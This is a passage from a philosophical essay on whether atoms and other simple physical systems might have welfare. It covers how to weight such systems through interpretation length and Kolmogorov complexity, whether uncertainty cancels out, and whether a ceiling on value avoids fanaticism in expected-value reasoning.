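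More concrete measures can give a weight of exactly zero. Tomasik suggested to Muehlhauser that insects and humans might be compared by their number of neurons, or by its square root. A honeybee has about a million neurons and a human about 86 billion, so the bee's weight would be about 10^-5 by the count and 3 × 10^-3 by the square root. Both are far above the break-even point of 10^-9 for insects. But an electron has no neurons, so its weight would be zero by either measure. Muehlhauser is wary of simple counts. A giant look-up table that imitated a human might go through many more steps than a brain does, but he still wouldn't care about it, because they would be the wrong kind of steps.

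Open Philanthropy also notes one way the two men might end up with similar priorities. Tomasik's weights may fall steeply as systems become simpler. If someone then treated every weight below some very small amount as zero, systems with those weights would count for nothing, as they do for Muehlhauser. Because this cut-off applies to weight, not probability, it would change the mind of someone like Ben, who is practically certain that each atom matters 10^-20 times as much as a person.

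It is hard to decide where to put the cut-off. If we set it at one millionth, the Earth's 10^30 bacteria would count for as much as 10^24 people if each bacterium's weight were just above the cut-off, and for nothing if it were just below. We could avoid this jump by subtracting a millionth from every weight, so that weights fall gradually to zero at the cut-off, but creatures well above it would still outweigh people if there were enough of them. On either version, someone who accepts the total view also has to explain why many small but real amounts of welfare should add up to nothing.

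### The length of the interpretation

Another way to set the weight is to measure how much of a mind the interpreter has to supply. An interpretation can be treated as a computer program that takes a complete description of a physical system and outputs the steps of a computation. If it needs many special rules, such as "this molecule means 0 now but 1 a moment later", the program will be long.

Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, proposes judging rival interpretations by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces each one. Like Chalmers, he also requires the right counterfactuals to hold. Millhouse (2018), in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations*, points out that the proposal makes implementation a matter of degree. He has considered ways of adding a threshold but doesn't endorse them.

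We can turn the ranking into weights by halving the weight for each bit, so that an interpretation *L* bits long has weight 2^-*L*. This is the probability of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. *Summary of UDASSA* uses the same idea in outlining a theory that treats observers as patterns of information. In this theory, a pattern's measure is the chance that a simple universal computer would output it when given a random program, which is roughly 2^-*K*, where *K* is the pattern's Kolmogorov complexity.

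Suppose it takes *L*0 bits to read a human mind off a human brain, and *L* bits to read one off some other object. The other mind then has 2^-(*L* − *L*0) times the weight of an ordinary one, so only the extra bits matter. If there are 10^80 atoms and 10^10 people, the atoms outnumber the people by a factor of 10^70, or about 2^233. The atoms would therefore have less total weight than the people if interpreting each atom as a mind took more than about 233 extra bits. Those 233 bits are very little information, equal to about 29 characters of ordinary text at eight bits per character.

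About 100 extra bits are enough to reduce a weight to 10^-30, the break-even point against Bostrom's 10^58 possible lives. A million extra bits would reduce it to about 10^-301,030, and even 10^80 objects with that weight would together count for practically nothing. Interpreting a stone as a human mind would probably take far more than a million bits. A brain has some 86 billion neurons, and since a stone contains nothing arranged like them, the interpreter would have to specify separately which parts of the stone stand for which neurons.

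Without Millhouse's condition about counterfactuals, the shortest "interpretation" of a stone might be a program that ignores the stone and computes a mind. *Summary of UDASSA* suggests that such a program could be fairly short, because it could generate a whole universe from simple laws and then pick out one observer, without listing that observer's brain state. The same program would produce the same mind for every stone, teapot and cloud. Millhouse's condition rules this program out because changing the stone would not change the output.

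Halving the weight for each bit is also essential. If weight were simply one divided by the length, an interpretation of 100 billion bits would still have a weight of 10^-11, and large numbers of objects would easily make up for that. Tomasik says that in theory he would care about all interpretations "inversely weighted by their complexity". Read literally, this would give the more generous rule of one divided by length, but he goes on to compare it with the coin-tossing measure, in which the shortest program provides most of the total.

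This way of setting weights heavily discounts human minds that are read into stones through contrived interpretations, but it barely discounts the simple processes that Tomasik worries about, because two repelling protons can be read as withdrawing from each other without an elaborate mapping. If protons matter very little, it must be because the computation itself has little value, and we can't work out how little from the length of the interpretation.

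### The cost for digital minds

Software can also be hard to read, and Leuenberger (2021), in *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, argues that realistic digital copies of brains would therefore be much less conscious than the originals. He imagines a scientist who scans your brain and simulates you in a copy of the room you are in. The room has a red door and a blue door. If you are the original, the red door earns you a large reward and the blue door leaves you poor. If you are the simulation, the red door leads to torture and the blue door ends the simulation painlessly.

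You can't tell which one you are, but Leuenberger thinks you should take the red door. A program that picks out your experience from all the physical events in the universe would be shorter if you were in a brain than if you were beneath layers of software. A difference of 20 bits would make it about a million times more likely that you are the original. Leuenberger says this ratio could concern either the probability that the simulation is conscious at all or how much consciousness it has. He prefers the second interpretation, so he would lower *w* in the wager and leave *p* unchanged.

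If he is right, someone who uses description length to dismiss stones may have to dismiss many future digital minds too. A million extra bits of interpretation would make a simulated person count for 10^-301,030 of a biological one, and Bostrom's 10^58 lives would together count for less than one biological life. The loss would depend on how the mind is engineered. Leuenberger expects a mind on hardware built like a brain to lose much less, and says it could in principle be more conscious than a biological one.

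Tomasik originally held a view that conflicts with all this: if you couldn't tell from the inside which of two versions of your brain you were, the two would deserve equal moral weight. By that standard, running a brain under many layers of software doesn't reduce its weight. In 2016, however, he came to regard the principle as slightly inadequate, because before applying it we have to decide which physical systems contain a version of you, and under some interpretation any physical process does. He still found it natural to give equal weight to all the versions that stand out clearly. A threshold of this kind would include digital people and exclude stones, but the formula 2^-*L* doesn't provide one.

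### How the weights add up within one stone

Even if each contrived interpretation of a stone has a tiny weight, the number of interpretations is unlimited, so their total weight could be enormous or infinite. For instance, there are 2^*L* strings of *L* bits. If every string were an interpretation with weight 2^-*L*, the strings of each length would add 1 to the total, which would be infinite because there is no limit on length.

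We can prevent this by writing the interpretations in a prefix-free code, in which no complete program is the beginning of another, so a computer can detect where each program ends. The programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a code. Their weights are one half, one quarter, one eighth and one eighth, which add up to 1.

No prefix-free code can do better. If you toss a fair coin repeatedly and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the chance that the sequence starts with a particular program of *L* bits is 2^-*L*. No sequence can start with two different programs from the code, because one of them would then be the beginning of the other. So the chances for all the programs can't add up to more than 1. This is the Kraft inequality.

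The weights of all the interpretations add up to at most 1, which settles the worry about dividing the stone's history more and more finely. If the 10^301 labellings of a stone's history in 1,000 stretches shared a total weight of 1 equally, each would get 10^-301, and finer division would only make the shares smaller.

But a total of 1 on this scale can equal many human minds. If interpreting a brain as a mind takes 1,000 bits, an ordinary mind has a weight of 2^-1,000, and the limit of 1 equals 2^1,000 ordinary minds. The inequality therefore shows that the stone's total is finite, but not that it is small. To show that it is small, we also need the earlier point that any interpretation of a stone as a mind must be very long, and that there aren't enough of these long interpretations to make up for their low individual weights.

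The limit also applies to each system separately, so 10^80 atoms can together have up to 10^80 times the limit. We could try to limit the total for the whole universe by also halving a system's weight for every bit needed to specify its location. Singling out one of 10^80 atoms takes about 266 bits, so this penalty would cancel the effect of their number. Leuenberger includes a similar penalty, which grows with the logarithm of the number of minds, when he calculates which mind you are likely to be. But if we used it to set moral weights, it would apply to people too. Each time the population doubled, it would take one more bit to single out each person, everyone would count half as much, and twice as many happy people would be no better, which contradicts the total view. Leuenberger doesn't want this result, since he takes it as obvious that 1,000 people have a hundred times as much consciousness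 as ten.

### The choice of description language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which a single short command means "treat this stone as a happy human mind", which would give that interpretation a large weight. If nothing makes one language better than another, the weights seem arbitrary.

The usual reply is that the choice of language can change the length of the shortest program only by a limited amount. Given any two general-purpose languages, we can write a translator from one to the other. A program in the first language, together with the translator, is a program in the second, so the shortest program for a given output in the second language is longer than the shortest in the first by at most the length of the translator. Millhouse and *Summary of UDASSA* both appeal to this.

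If an interpretation of a stone needs 100 billion extra bits, a 1,000-bit translator between languages makes no practical difference. But 1,000 bits correspond to a factor of about 10^301, and the wager over hydrogen atoms depends on only 233 bits. For anything with a fairly short interpretation, the choice of language could therefore decide whether it outweighs humanity. We can require the language to be simple, as Leuenberger does by choosing a very simple computer as his standard. But we then need a way to measure the simplicity of computers, and two people who disagreed about the language might well disagree about that.

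### Uncertainty about how to set the weights

None of these methods is secure enough for anyone to be certain of it. A person who takes expected value seriously will give each some credence and use the average weight. Suppose Dora has only two in mind. On the strict one, an atom has a weight of 10^-1,000. On the generous one, it has a weight of 10^-20. She has a credence of 99% in the strict measure and 1% in the generous one. (To keep things simple, assume she has no other doubts about whether atoms have welfare.) Her expected weight for an atom is

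0.99 × 10^-1,000 + 0.01 × 10^-20,

which is almost exactly 10^-22. Multiplied by 10^80 atoms, this equals 10^58 people. The strict measure on its own would have given 10^-920 of one person. Dora is nearly sure that atoms don't matter in any practical sense, but her calculation puts them far ahead of everyone alive.

Becoming more confident that the generous measure is wrong hardly helps her. Even if her credence in it falls to one in a million, the atoms still count for as much as 10^54 people. To bring their weight down to the break-even point of 10^-70, she would need a credence of 10^-50, since 10^-50 × 10^-20 = 10^-70. That is about the probability of tossing 166 heads in a row. Against Bostrom's 10^58 lives, a credence of 10^-10 would be enough, which is less extreme but still hard to justify for a view that serious people hold.

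Even if the strict measure gave a weight of exactly zero instead of 10^-1,000, the expected weight would still be 10^-22. Muehlhauser's position therefore protects Dora only if she is almost completely certain of it. The generous measure dominates because the calculation multiplies credences by weights, and credences of 1% and 99% differ far less than weights of 10^-20 and 10^-1,000. Dora is now in a position like Anna's, although her doubt is about how much atoms matter rather than what happens inside them.

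One could object that the two measures may not share a common unit. Dora counts an ordinary human mind as 1 on both, but her result could reverse if she chose a different unit. This difficulty is known as the two-envelopes problem.

It is also unclear what Dora's 1% credence means. Bostrom and Leuenberger treat the quantity of experience in a system as a matter of fact, so uncertainty about it resembles uncertainty about any other fact. Tomasik thinks that deciding how far a physical process counts as suffering is more like deciding what we care about. He and Muehlhauser doubted that any experiment could settle their disagreement, although they thought they might learn a little from seeing how their views shifted as they took in more facts. On Tomasik's view, her 1% might mean a 1% chance that she would accept the generous measure after ideal reflection. It might also mean that she already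 cares about atoms in the generous way, but only slightly, in which case she need not multiply anything by 10^80.

Tomasik doesn't let the most generous measure determine his priorities. Open Philanthropy reports that he finds it unappealing for physics to dominate his moral concerns, and that to some extent he would like to limit them to animals such as complex vertebrates. In practice he uses something like a moral parliament, which gives each of the different intuitions some weight and finds a compromise between them. Anyone who takes this approach gives up the expected-value sum when choosing between measures, even if they use it for everything else.

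## Would this welfare change what anyone should do?

In Dora's calculation, the atoms of the observable universe count for as much as 10^58 people, but that figure alone gives her no reason to do anything. Welfare that stays the same whatever she does adds the same amount to the expected value of every option, so it does not affect how the options rank.

The wager therefore needs a sixth premise: some available act changes the welfare in matter in a direction we can predict. Suppose an act affects *n* atoms. If atoms have welfare at all, it makes each of them better or worse off by one unit times the weight *w*. Let *q* be the probability that the change is for the better. The expected gain is *p* × *w* × *n* × *q*, the expected loss is *p* × *w* × *n* × (1 − *q*), and the difference is

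*p* × *w* × *n* × (2*q* − 1).

The act is better than an ordinary good deed worth *m* units only if this product is greater than *m*. At *q* = 51%, the last factor is 0.02, which divides the act's expected value by only fifty. But if *q* is exactly one half, the factor is zero, and so is the expected value, however many atoms there are.

### What anyone could do to atoms

Tomasik's essay on Reducing Suffering suggests several ways to alter the welfare in matter. To evaluate each one, we need to know whether it produces more or less of whatever has welfare, and whether that welfare is good or bad on balance. Tomasik thinks happiness in physics is about as likely to outweigh suffering as the reverse, at least as a typical person would judge it, because he expects processes resembling avoidance to roughly balance those resembling seeking.

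Building computers adds complex computations, which might have welfare of their own, but its effect on any welfare in the atoms is unclear. The silicon atoms in a chip attract and repel their neighbours, as they did in sand. Tomasik wonders whether a computer's waste heat also has moral status, and whether an inefficient machine would then matter more per operation than an efficient one.

Changing the temperature of matter is just as hard to assess. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *k* × *T* × ln 2 joules, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. That is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature, and a hundredth of that at 3 K, roughly the temperature of empty space. The same energy can therefore erase a hundred times as many bits in the cold. Computing in the cold produces more welfare if welfare depends on the number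 of bits processed, but cooling produces less if welfare depends on how fast particles move. Tomasik also considers the possibility that welfare depends on energy, in which case the total can't change, because energy is conserved.

His other examples include turning the Sun's matter into heavier elements, in case the Sun is more painful than an asteroid, and slowing down nuclear fission, in case energy is more painful than matter. He has no evidence for either possibility, and he calls comparing such processes "almost an absurd task at present".

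Gottlieb and Fischer (2024) explain in *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism* why evidence is so hard to find. They discuss the kind of panpsychism on which experience is part of an electron's intrinsic nature, but the difficulty also arises for Tomasik's kind. Electrons move away from one another and towards protons. If eels behaved like this, we would infer that they disliked each other's company, and what we know about eels' evolution and bodies would support the inference. Nothing comparable supports the same inference about electrons. Tomasik isn't even sure that attraction and repulsion differ morally, since any force on a particle might mean that it is dissatisfied with its present state.

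We may not know whether even a dramatic physical effect is good or bad. When an electron meets a positron, its antimatter counterpart, both disappear and leave two photons. Gottlieb and Fischer suggest that we could regard this as the electron's death. On a common view, death harms you if the rest of your life would have been good and benefits you if it would have been bad. The electron might otherwise have lasted as long as the universe, so its death may be very bad or very good for it, but we have no idea which.

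Only changes to the far future could affect welfare on the scale of Tomasik's long-run totals. One such change could occur if empty space is not in its lowest energy state. If some region fell into a lower state, a bubble of altered physics would spread from it at nearly the speed of light, destroying chemistry as we know it. Tomasik uses this example to show that physics might be alterable, and he says explicitly that he is not recommending it. The change would destroy almost everything people value, and the new state might contain more suffering. It might also happen anyway within billions of years. He thinks there may be better, undiscovered methods, but he worries that our descendants might use them to liven up a universe that was becoming peaceful.

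Someone could object that nothing we do to physics would make a lasting difference. If random fluctuations continue long enough, they will assemble a superintelligence that does whatever our descendants could have done. Tomasik replies that our descendants' changes would still matter for an astronomically long time before then. If several permanent changes were possible, our descendants could also choose among them deliberately, while a superintelligence assembled by chance might make any of them.

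The welfare of minds that exist only under contrived interpretations may not change what anyone should do. If you heat or smash Putnam's stone, its history can still be divided into 1,000 stretches, with the same 2^1,000 labellings, and as many of these match happy minds and miserable minds as before. So if every labelling counts equally, it makes no difference how anyone treats the stone. If simpler interpretations count for more, the stone's treatment could matter, because some histories are easier to read as minds than others, but only a little, because any interpretation of a stone as a mind would then have almost no weight.

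### Turning matter into digital minds

The direction of the effect matters most for plans to settle space and build digital minds from its matter. Shulman and Bostrom argue that such minds might get far more welfare than people do from the same resources. The minds could run thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than a brain, and engineers could remove the boredom and tolerance that limit human pleasure. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Leaving matter unused therefore looks wasteful, but according to the wager, that matter may already contain welfare.

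A kilogram of water contains about 10^26 atoms, which at Dora's expected weight of 10^-22 per atom have as much at stake as 10,000 people. Suppose a kilogram of computer, made from a similar number of atoms, runs one digital mind at human speed. The atoms still exist inside the computer, so only the change in their welfare matters. Losing more than one ten-thousandth of what is at stake for them would outweigh the benefit of running the digital mind, while gaining one ten-thousandth would double that benefit. If the mind ran a million times faster, it would have a million years of experience in each calendar year. Even if the atoms then lost everything at stake for them, their loss would be only a hundredth of the mind's gain.

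The comparison depends on what the faint welfare in matter varies with, but not on the size of the universe, since more matter means both more atoms and more possible computers. The table shows what follows if a civilisation turns hot matter, such as a star's, into cold computers. "Neither" means the atoms give no reason for or against doing so.

| Welfare in matter depends on | Effect on its amount | If it is mostly bad | If it is mostly good |
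|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and motion | Less of it | Favours expansion | Favours restraint |
| Bits processed | More of it | Favours restraint | Favours expansion |
| Total energy | No change | Neither | Neither |

People who focus on reducing suffering often worry that space settlement could create vast numbers of minds that suffer. Tomasik notes that they might view it more favourably if lifeless matter were already suffering and a civilisation could relieve it. But the people running that civilisation might prefer to add happiness, or might value complexity for its own sake, and either aim would be a reason to increase physical activity. Creating more physics may also be easier than removing what exists. He is unsure whether, on balance, people who share his priorities should promote concern for physics.

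### Whether ignorance cancels out

Arepo, a commenter on the online forum Felicifia, replied that if we don't know what is good or bad for matter, perhaps we should treat the possible benefits and harms of any act as equal. Tomasik had considered much the same idea in his 2006 email. Gottlieb and Fischer reach a similar conclusion. They accept that if pain is bad, it is bad for electrons too. But since we don't know what causes electrons pain, they see no reason to change how we treat them.

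Tomasik later objected that a little more reflection might show that happiness and suffering in matter are not perfectly balanced. He suspects that people stop thinking at this point because they don't want to find that they must spend their lives helping atoms instead of animals.

A very small imbalance would be enough. A tank holding a cubic metre of water contains about 10^29 atoms, which at Dora's expected weight have as much at stake as ten million people. Suppose she thinks that keeping the tank hot is almost certainly neutral for the atoms, but has a credence of one in a million in an argument that it makes them better off. This is equivalent to a *q* of 50.00005%, so the factor 2*q* − 1 is one millionth. Keeping the tank hot for a year would then be worth as much as giving ten people a good year of life.

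But her small credence has to favour one direction. If she gives equal credence to an argument that heat makes atoms worse off, the expected value goes back to zero. Even if Dora thinks the good and bad effects probably don't cancel exactly, she has to say which is greater, and without any evidence her credences in the two directions may well be equal.

She might instead refuse to give an exact probability and say only that *q* lies between 49% and 51%. The expected value of heating the tank would then lie anywhere between harming 200,000 people and helping 200,000. That range doesn't justify buying a heater, but it also doesn't show that the expected value is zero, as the cancellation reply claims.

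Tomasik's point about reflection works better as an argument for learning more. Suppose there is one chance in a million that Dora could find out whether atoms fare better hot or cold, and that either answer is equally likely. Until she knows, heating and cooling both have an expected value of zero. Once she knows, she can choose the better temperature. The chance to learn is therefore worth a millionth of what is at stake in the tank, or ten people.

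He also points out that the balance is already uneven for anyone who gives suffering more weight than happiness. Suppose good and bad moments are equally common and equally intense, but bad ones count twice as much. Each pair of moments is then worth 1 − 2 = −1. On this view, it would be better if matter contained fewer experiences, whatever the facts about electrons. This imbalance is much larger than one part in a million, but it depends on a disputed ethical view. Dora also still needs to know whether heating the water produces more experience or less before she can decide what to do with the tank.

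Even if we knew that some hidden welfare was bad, we might be unable to improve it. Coleman (2025), in *Panpsychism's problem of evil?*, imagines receiving a message from his own visual cortex, which complains of a life of forced labour. He argues that if panpsychism is true, many parts of the brain are probably conscious subjects whose lives don't suit such sophisticated minds. This is a reason to expect the hidden welfare to be bad, though only for systems with billions of neurons, not for stones or atoms. But we can't free the visual cortex without killing the person, which would destroy the cortex too.

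### Other risks of astronomical suffering

An act that helps atoms in expectation still has to be better than the alternatives. Vinding, in *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, argues that the right comparison is not only with the animals and people alive today. We should also include the risk of futures containing astronomical numbers of beings in obvious torment. He thinks this risk massively outweighs the risk of suffering in simple systems, because it is less speculative and more likely to involve the worst kinds of suffering. (He also mentions the view that no number of tiny discomforts could be worse than one case of extreme suffering.)

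Whether he is right depends on how small *p* × *w* is. Newberry's largest scenario has 10^56 years of digital life. Suppose that in a bad version of it, one year in a million is spent in torment, and that some project reduces the probability of that version by one in a billion. The project prevents an expected 10^41 years of torment. Over the same period there would be 10^92 atom-years, which at Dora's expected weight have as much at stake as 10^70 years of human life. A project to help the atoms would be worth as much as the first project if it had a 10^-29 chance of improving all their lives. But if *p* × *w* were 10^-60, the atoms would have only 10^32 years at stake, and preventing torment would be far better even if helping the atoms were certain to succeed.

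The two projects also differ in how well we can predict whether they would do good or harm. Almost everyone agrees that less torment would be better, and we know a good deal about what torments minds like ours.

Vinding also argues that anyone who takes remote benefits seriously must take remote harms seriously too. Drawing attention to suffering in physics might increase extreme suffering overall, by distracting people from more important problems or by making those who want to reduce suffering look absurd. He doesn't claim that it would. But if a campaign on behalf of electrons raised the probability of the bad future by one in a billion, it would add an expected 10^41 years of torment.

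### If we live in a simulation

Even a 99% chance that we live in a simulation with little detailed physics barely changes the expected number of atoms, but it may make a larger difference to what we can achieve. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, argues that you should count the effects of all your copies, meaning all physical systems whose decisions exactly mirror yours. Simulations that are short or leave out detail take less computation, so they may contain most of your copies.

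Suppose there are a trillion simulated copies of you for every one in a universe with complete physics. If you help a neighbour, your copies help a trillion neighbours, provided the simulations include them. If you heat a tank of water, only one tank in a trillion contains all its atoms. Relative to helping people, the value of heating the tank therefore falls by a factor of a trillion, from the equivalent of ten people to one hundred-billionth of a person. The computers that run the simulations are also made of atoms, but heating a simulated tank needn't heat the computer.

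This is a serious problem for small, everyday versions of the wager, but not for the most ambitious ones. Dividing Dora's 10^70 years by a trillion still leaves 10^58. Tomasik says permanently changing fundamental physics might outweigh any number of good deeds repeated across simulations, if one cares enough about physics. He also thinks simulated people could influence the universe outside, for instance by writing ethical arguments that the simulators might read, though they would have much less influence than people living in that universe.

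### Research as the top priority

Research can be valuable even when nothing we could do now would be, so someone might conclude that we should devote huge resources to studying the welfare of electrons. Gottlieb and Fischer reply that this objection requires a maximising decision theory, which is controversial. Nobody knows how to begin such research, and Gottlieb and Fischer think its chance of success is so low that we have no duty to pursue it. They compare electrons to sentient aliens too far away for us to affect.

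Someone who rejects the wager's fifth premise can give this reply, but Dora can't dismiss the research just because the odds are poor, since she sets her priorities by expected value. By her figures, the research would be worth more than the project to prevent torment if it had a better than 10^-29 chance of improving all the atoms' lives.

She does have a reason to wait, because nobody will be able to rebuild stars or alter the vacuum for a very long time, and the people who eventually can will know far more physics. Tomasik expects that most of these questions will have to wait for our distant descendants. For now, he favours making people wiser, more cooperative and more altruistic, which might also help atoms more than studying them today would.

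The research could also do harm. Suppose it shows how to make matter more or less active, and happiness and suffering always change by equal amounts. Someone who counts suffering twice as heavily as happiness would want less activity, while someone who values complexity would want more. If there is a 60% chance that the people in power would use the discovery to increase activity and a 40% chance that they would use it to reduce activity, then *q* for the suffering-focused person is 40% and 2*q* − 1 is −0.2. The research is then harmful in expectation by that person's standards, and the reason not to do it grows stronger with the number of atoms.

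## Would a ceiling on value stop the argument, and at what cost?

The number of atoms matters so much in these calculations because the total view sets no limit on how good or bad a world can be. If we set a limit, extra welfare would still make the world better, but by smaller and smaller amounts as the world's value approached the ceiling. Past some point, finding more atoms would make almost no difference.

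A simple formula that works this way is

*V* = *B* × (1 − e^(−*x*/*k*)).

Here *x* is the amount of good welfare in the world, counted in ordinary human lives, *V* is the world's value, and *B* is the ceiling. *k* sets how fast the value approaches the ceiling, and e is about 2.718. A world with *k* lives reaches 63% of the ceiling, one with 3*k* lives reaches 95%, and one with 10*k* lives reaches 99.995%.

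Suppose *B* and *k* are both a trillion, so that the first life is worth almost exactly 1. The 10^10 people alive today are then worth 9.95 × 10^9, only half a percent less than on the total view. But if atoms have as much welfare as 10^60 people, as Ben believes, all that welfare is worth only 10^12.

This cap shrinks Anna's wager to almost nothing. She gave a 1 in 10^20 chance that an atom matters as much as a person, and on the total view this gave the atoms an expected value of 10^60 people. With the cap, their expected value is 10^-20 × 10^12, or a hundred-millionth of one life. Dora has 1% credence in the generous measure, so the atoms' expected value falls from 10^58 people to 10^10, about the number alive today. The hypothesis can outweigh the present population only if its credence is at least about 1%, however many atoms there are.

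The result depends on where we put the ceiling. The table keeps *k* equal to *B* and shows the value, in lives, of the present population and of Bostrom's 10^58 possible future lives. It also shows the most value that matter could add for someone whose credence that matter has welfare is one in a million.

| Ceiling | People alive today | 10^58 future lives | Most that matter can add |
|---|---|---|---|
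| 10^12 | 9.95 × 10^9 | 10^12 | 10^6 |
| 10^30 | 10^10 | 10^30 | 10^24 |
| 10^58 | 10^10 | 6.3 × 10^57 | 10^52 |

At that credence, matter outweighs the present population unless the ceiling is below 10^16. But with so low a ceiling, a future of 10^58 lives is also worth no more than 10^16. Someone who uses a ceiling to keep matter from outweighing living people therefore has to give up most of the case for prioritizing the distant future.

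### If matter has already used up the value

These figures are based on the assumption that the welfare in matter is something we might create. But if atoms have welfare, they have it already, and the world's value may be close to the ceiling before we do anything.

With *B* equal to *k*, one more life adds about e^(−*x*/*k*) to the value of a world that already has *x* lives' worth of welfare. If atoms have no welfare, *x* is about 10^10 and the extra life is worth 0.99. If Ben is right, *x* is 10^60 and the extra life is worth e^(−10^48), a decimal point followed by more than 10^47 zeros.

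If Ben were completely certain, the ceiling wouldn't change his priorities. Suppose he could either save one person or heat a tank of water. The tank holds 10^29 atoms, and at his weight of 10^-20 per atom, heating it would do as much good as saving a billion people. The ceiling shrinks both benefits by almost the same factor, so heating the tank is still about a billion times better.

Now suppose Ben thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that atoms don't matter at all. If they don't, saving the person is worth about 1, so its expected value is at least a millionth of a life. The tank helps only if atoms do matter, and then its value is a billion times e^(−10^48), which is still practically zero, so Ben should save the person.

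Most people would welcome that conclusion, but Ben reaches it in a strange way. He believes the tank would almost certainly do as much good as helping a billion people, yet the ceiling makes him pass it up because of what he considers a one-in-a-million chance that atoms don't matter. Anna likewise acted on a remote chance when she neglected people in case atoms do matter.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a similar case that doesn't involve atoms. The people of a utopia have good evidence that their ancestors also lived well, but they can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a horrible past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the history books are right. Another would benefit a few people, and only if the conspiracy is real. If value has a ceiling, the second policy can be better, because a world with such a good past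 is already near it and has almost no room for improvement.

Suffering in matter would have the same effect if value also had a floor at −*B*. A world near the floor can hardly get worse, and relieving one person hardly makes it better. Total value would stay far from both limits, where individual people count, only if happiness and suffering in matter balanced almost exactly. Even if each atom were happy or miserable at random, one kind would typically outnumber the other by about 10^40 atoms. At Ben's weight, that surplus equals 10^20 people, which is still 10^8 times *k*.

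A very large change could still matter, since turning all matter from misery to happiness would take the world from the floor on value to the ceiling, a gain of 2 × 10^12 lives. But at Dora's 1% credence, a project with a 10^-29 chance of doing this is worth only 2 × 10^-19 of a life. Without limits on value, the same chance made helping the atoms as important as preventing 10^41 years of torment.

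### A ceiling on the difference an act makes

We could keep the atoms from making people worthless by applying the ceiling to the change an act brings about. In the formula, *x* would then be the welfare an act adds compared with what would have happened otherwise. Saving a person would be worth 1 whether or not atoms have welfare.

This brings back the smaller versions of the wager. If Ben is right, heating the tank adds a billion lives' worth of welfare. That is far below the trillion at which the ceiling begins to matter, so he should heat it. The ceiling weakens the case only for the largest projects. For Dora, improving the lives of all atoms is worth at most 1% of a trillion, or 10^10 lives, multiplied by the chance of success. It is better than saving one person for certain only if that chance is above one in ten billion.

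Capping differences also leads people to make a series of apparent gains that returns them to where they started. Suppose a spinner will land on red, green or blue with equal probability, and the world will then contain 0, 1 or 2 trillion good lives respectively. You can change the rule so that red gives 1 trillion, green gives 2 and blue gives 0. The chance of each total stays the same, so nothing has improved. But your act adds a trillion lives if the spinner lands on red or green, and removes two trillion if it lands on blue. If losses follow the same formula as gains, each gain counts as 0.632 trillion lives and the loss as 0.865 trillion, so the change seems to gain 0.133 trillion lives on average. Making the same change twice more restores the original rule, after three apparent gains of 0.133 trillion lives each.

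Tarsney (2026) proves a general version of this in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*. Suppose you always prefer a large enough sure improvement to a small enough increase, say one in a million, in the probability of a better outcome, however good that outcome is. Tarsney imagines a million equally likely states. Each step improves the outcome in every state by one increment, then takes a million increments away from one state, a different one each time. You prefer every step, because it offers a sure improvement in exchange for a one-in-a-million chance of a loss. After a million steps, each state has gained and lost a million increments, so you are back where you started.

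A ceiling on the world's total avoids such circles, because it gives each option a single number. But a tiny change in risk can still beat a sure benefit. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the world will contain 10 trillion good lives and a 1% chance that it will contain none. On the total view, saving 1,000 lives for certain is exactly as good as reducing the chance of an empty world by one in ten billion. With a ceiling of a trillion, the 1,000 lives are worth only about 10, because they add almost nothing if the world is already near the ceiling, and there is only a 1% chance that it isn't. The reduction in risk is worth 100, so the ceiling makes it about ten times as good as the sure benefit.

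### The devil's trades

In Beckstead and Thomas's example, each trade with the devil multiplies your remaining years by ten but reduces your probability of getting them by 0.1%. After *n* trades, you have a 0.999^*n* probability of getting 10^*n* years.

Suppose the value of your remaining years follows the formula, with *k* equal to 1,000 years. The third ticket, for 1,000 years, has an expected value of 63.0% of the ceiling. The fourth, for 10,000 years, is worth 99.6%, and the fifth, for 100,000 years, is worth 99.5%. You should therefore accept the fourth trade and refuse the fifth, even if the devil raises the fifth offer to 10^100 years. The value of 10,000 years is so close to the ceiling that no number of extra years can make up for the 0.1% drop in probability. A larger *k* only postpones the refusal. If *k* were a billion years, you would stop at ten billion.

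Stopping at any point is timid, and Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory must accept at least one of three unattractive conclusions: it is timid, fanatical or non-transitive. If a theory isn't timid, some larger good always makes up for a slight loss of probability. Starting from any sure good, we can therefore find a larger but slightly less likely good that is better, then another that is better than the second, and so on. If each step multiplies the probability by 0.999, about 60,000 steps bring it down to 10^-26, Charity Z's chance of success, and more steps bring it as close to zero as we like. If "better than" is also transitive, meaning that *A* is better than *C* whenever *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*, then the last long shot is better than the original sure good, which makes the theory fanatical.

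A non-transitive theory can accept every trade and still rank the first ticket above the last. The devil could then sell you the first ticket back for a fee and start again. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this option aside, but they grant that the problems with the other two are a fair reason to take it more seriously.

Timid theories require us to refuse some very attractive offers, even ones where the chance of winning is modest to begin with. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000, but the new machine will malfunction 1% of the times it is triggered and then save only 999. Nearly everyone would accept. The engineer keeps offering upgrades, each of which multiplies the number saved when the machine works by ten and reduces the number saved when it malfunctions by one. After 1,000 upgrades, the machine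 saves 10^1,003 people when it works and nobody when it malfunctions. Together, the upgrades enormously increase the number of people who could be saved and lower the chance of saving anyone only from 10% to 9.9%. Timid theories sometimes rule out such a trade.

With our ceiling of a trillion, we refuse the upgrade from 10^14 people to 10^15. The extra 900 trillion people are worth about 10^-32 of a life, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving one person fewer outweighs a nearly 10% chance of saving them. The ceiling lets a small probability dominate this decision, although it was supposed to stop tiny probabilities from dominating our decisions.

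### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that fanaticism is more plausible than what we would have to accept to avoid it. Avoiding it would mean refusing trades like the devil's. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper explains that it would also mean either treating high-stakes and low-stakes decisions inconsistently or being absurdly sensitive to tiny changes in probability.

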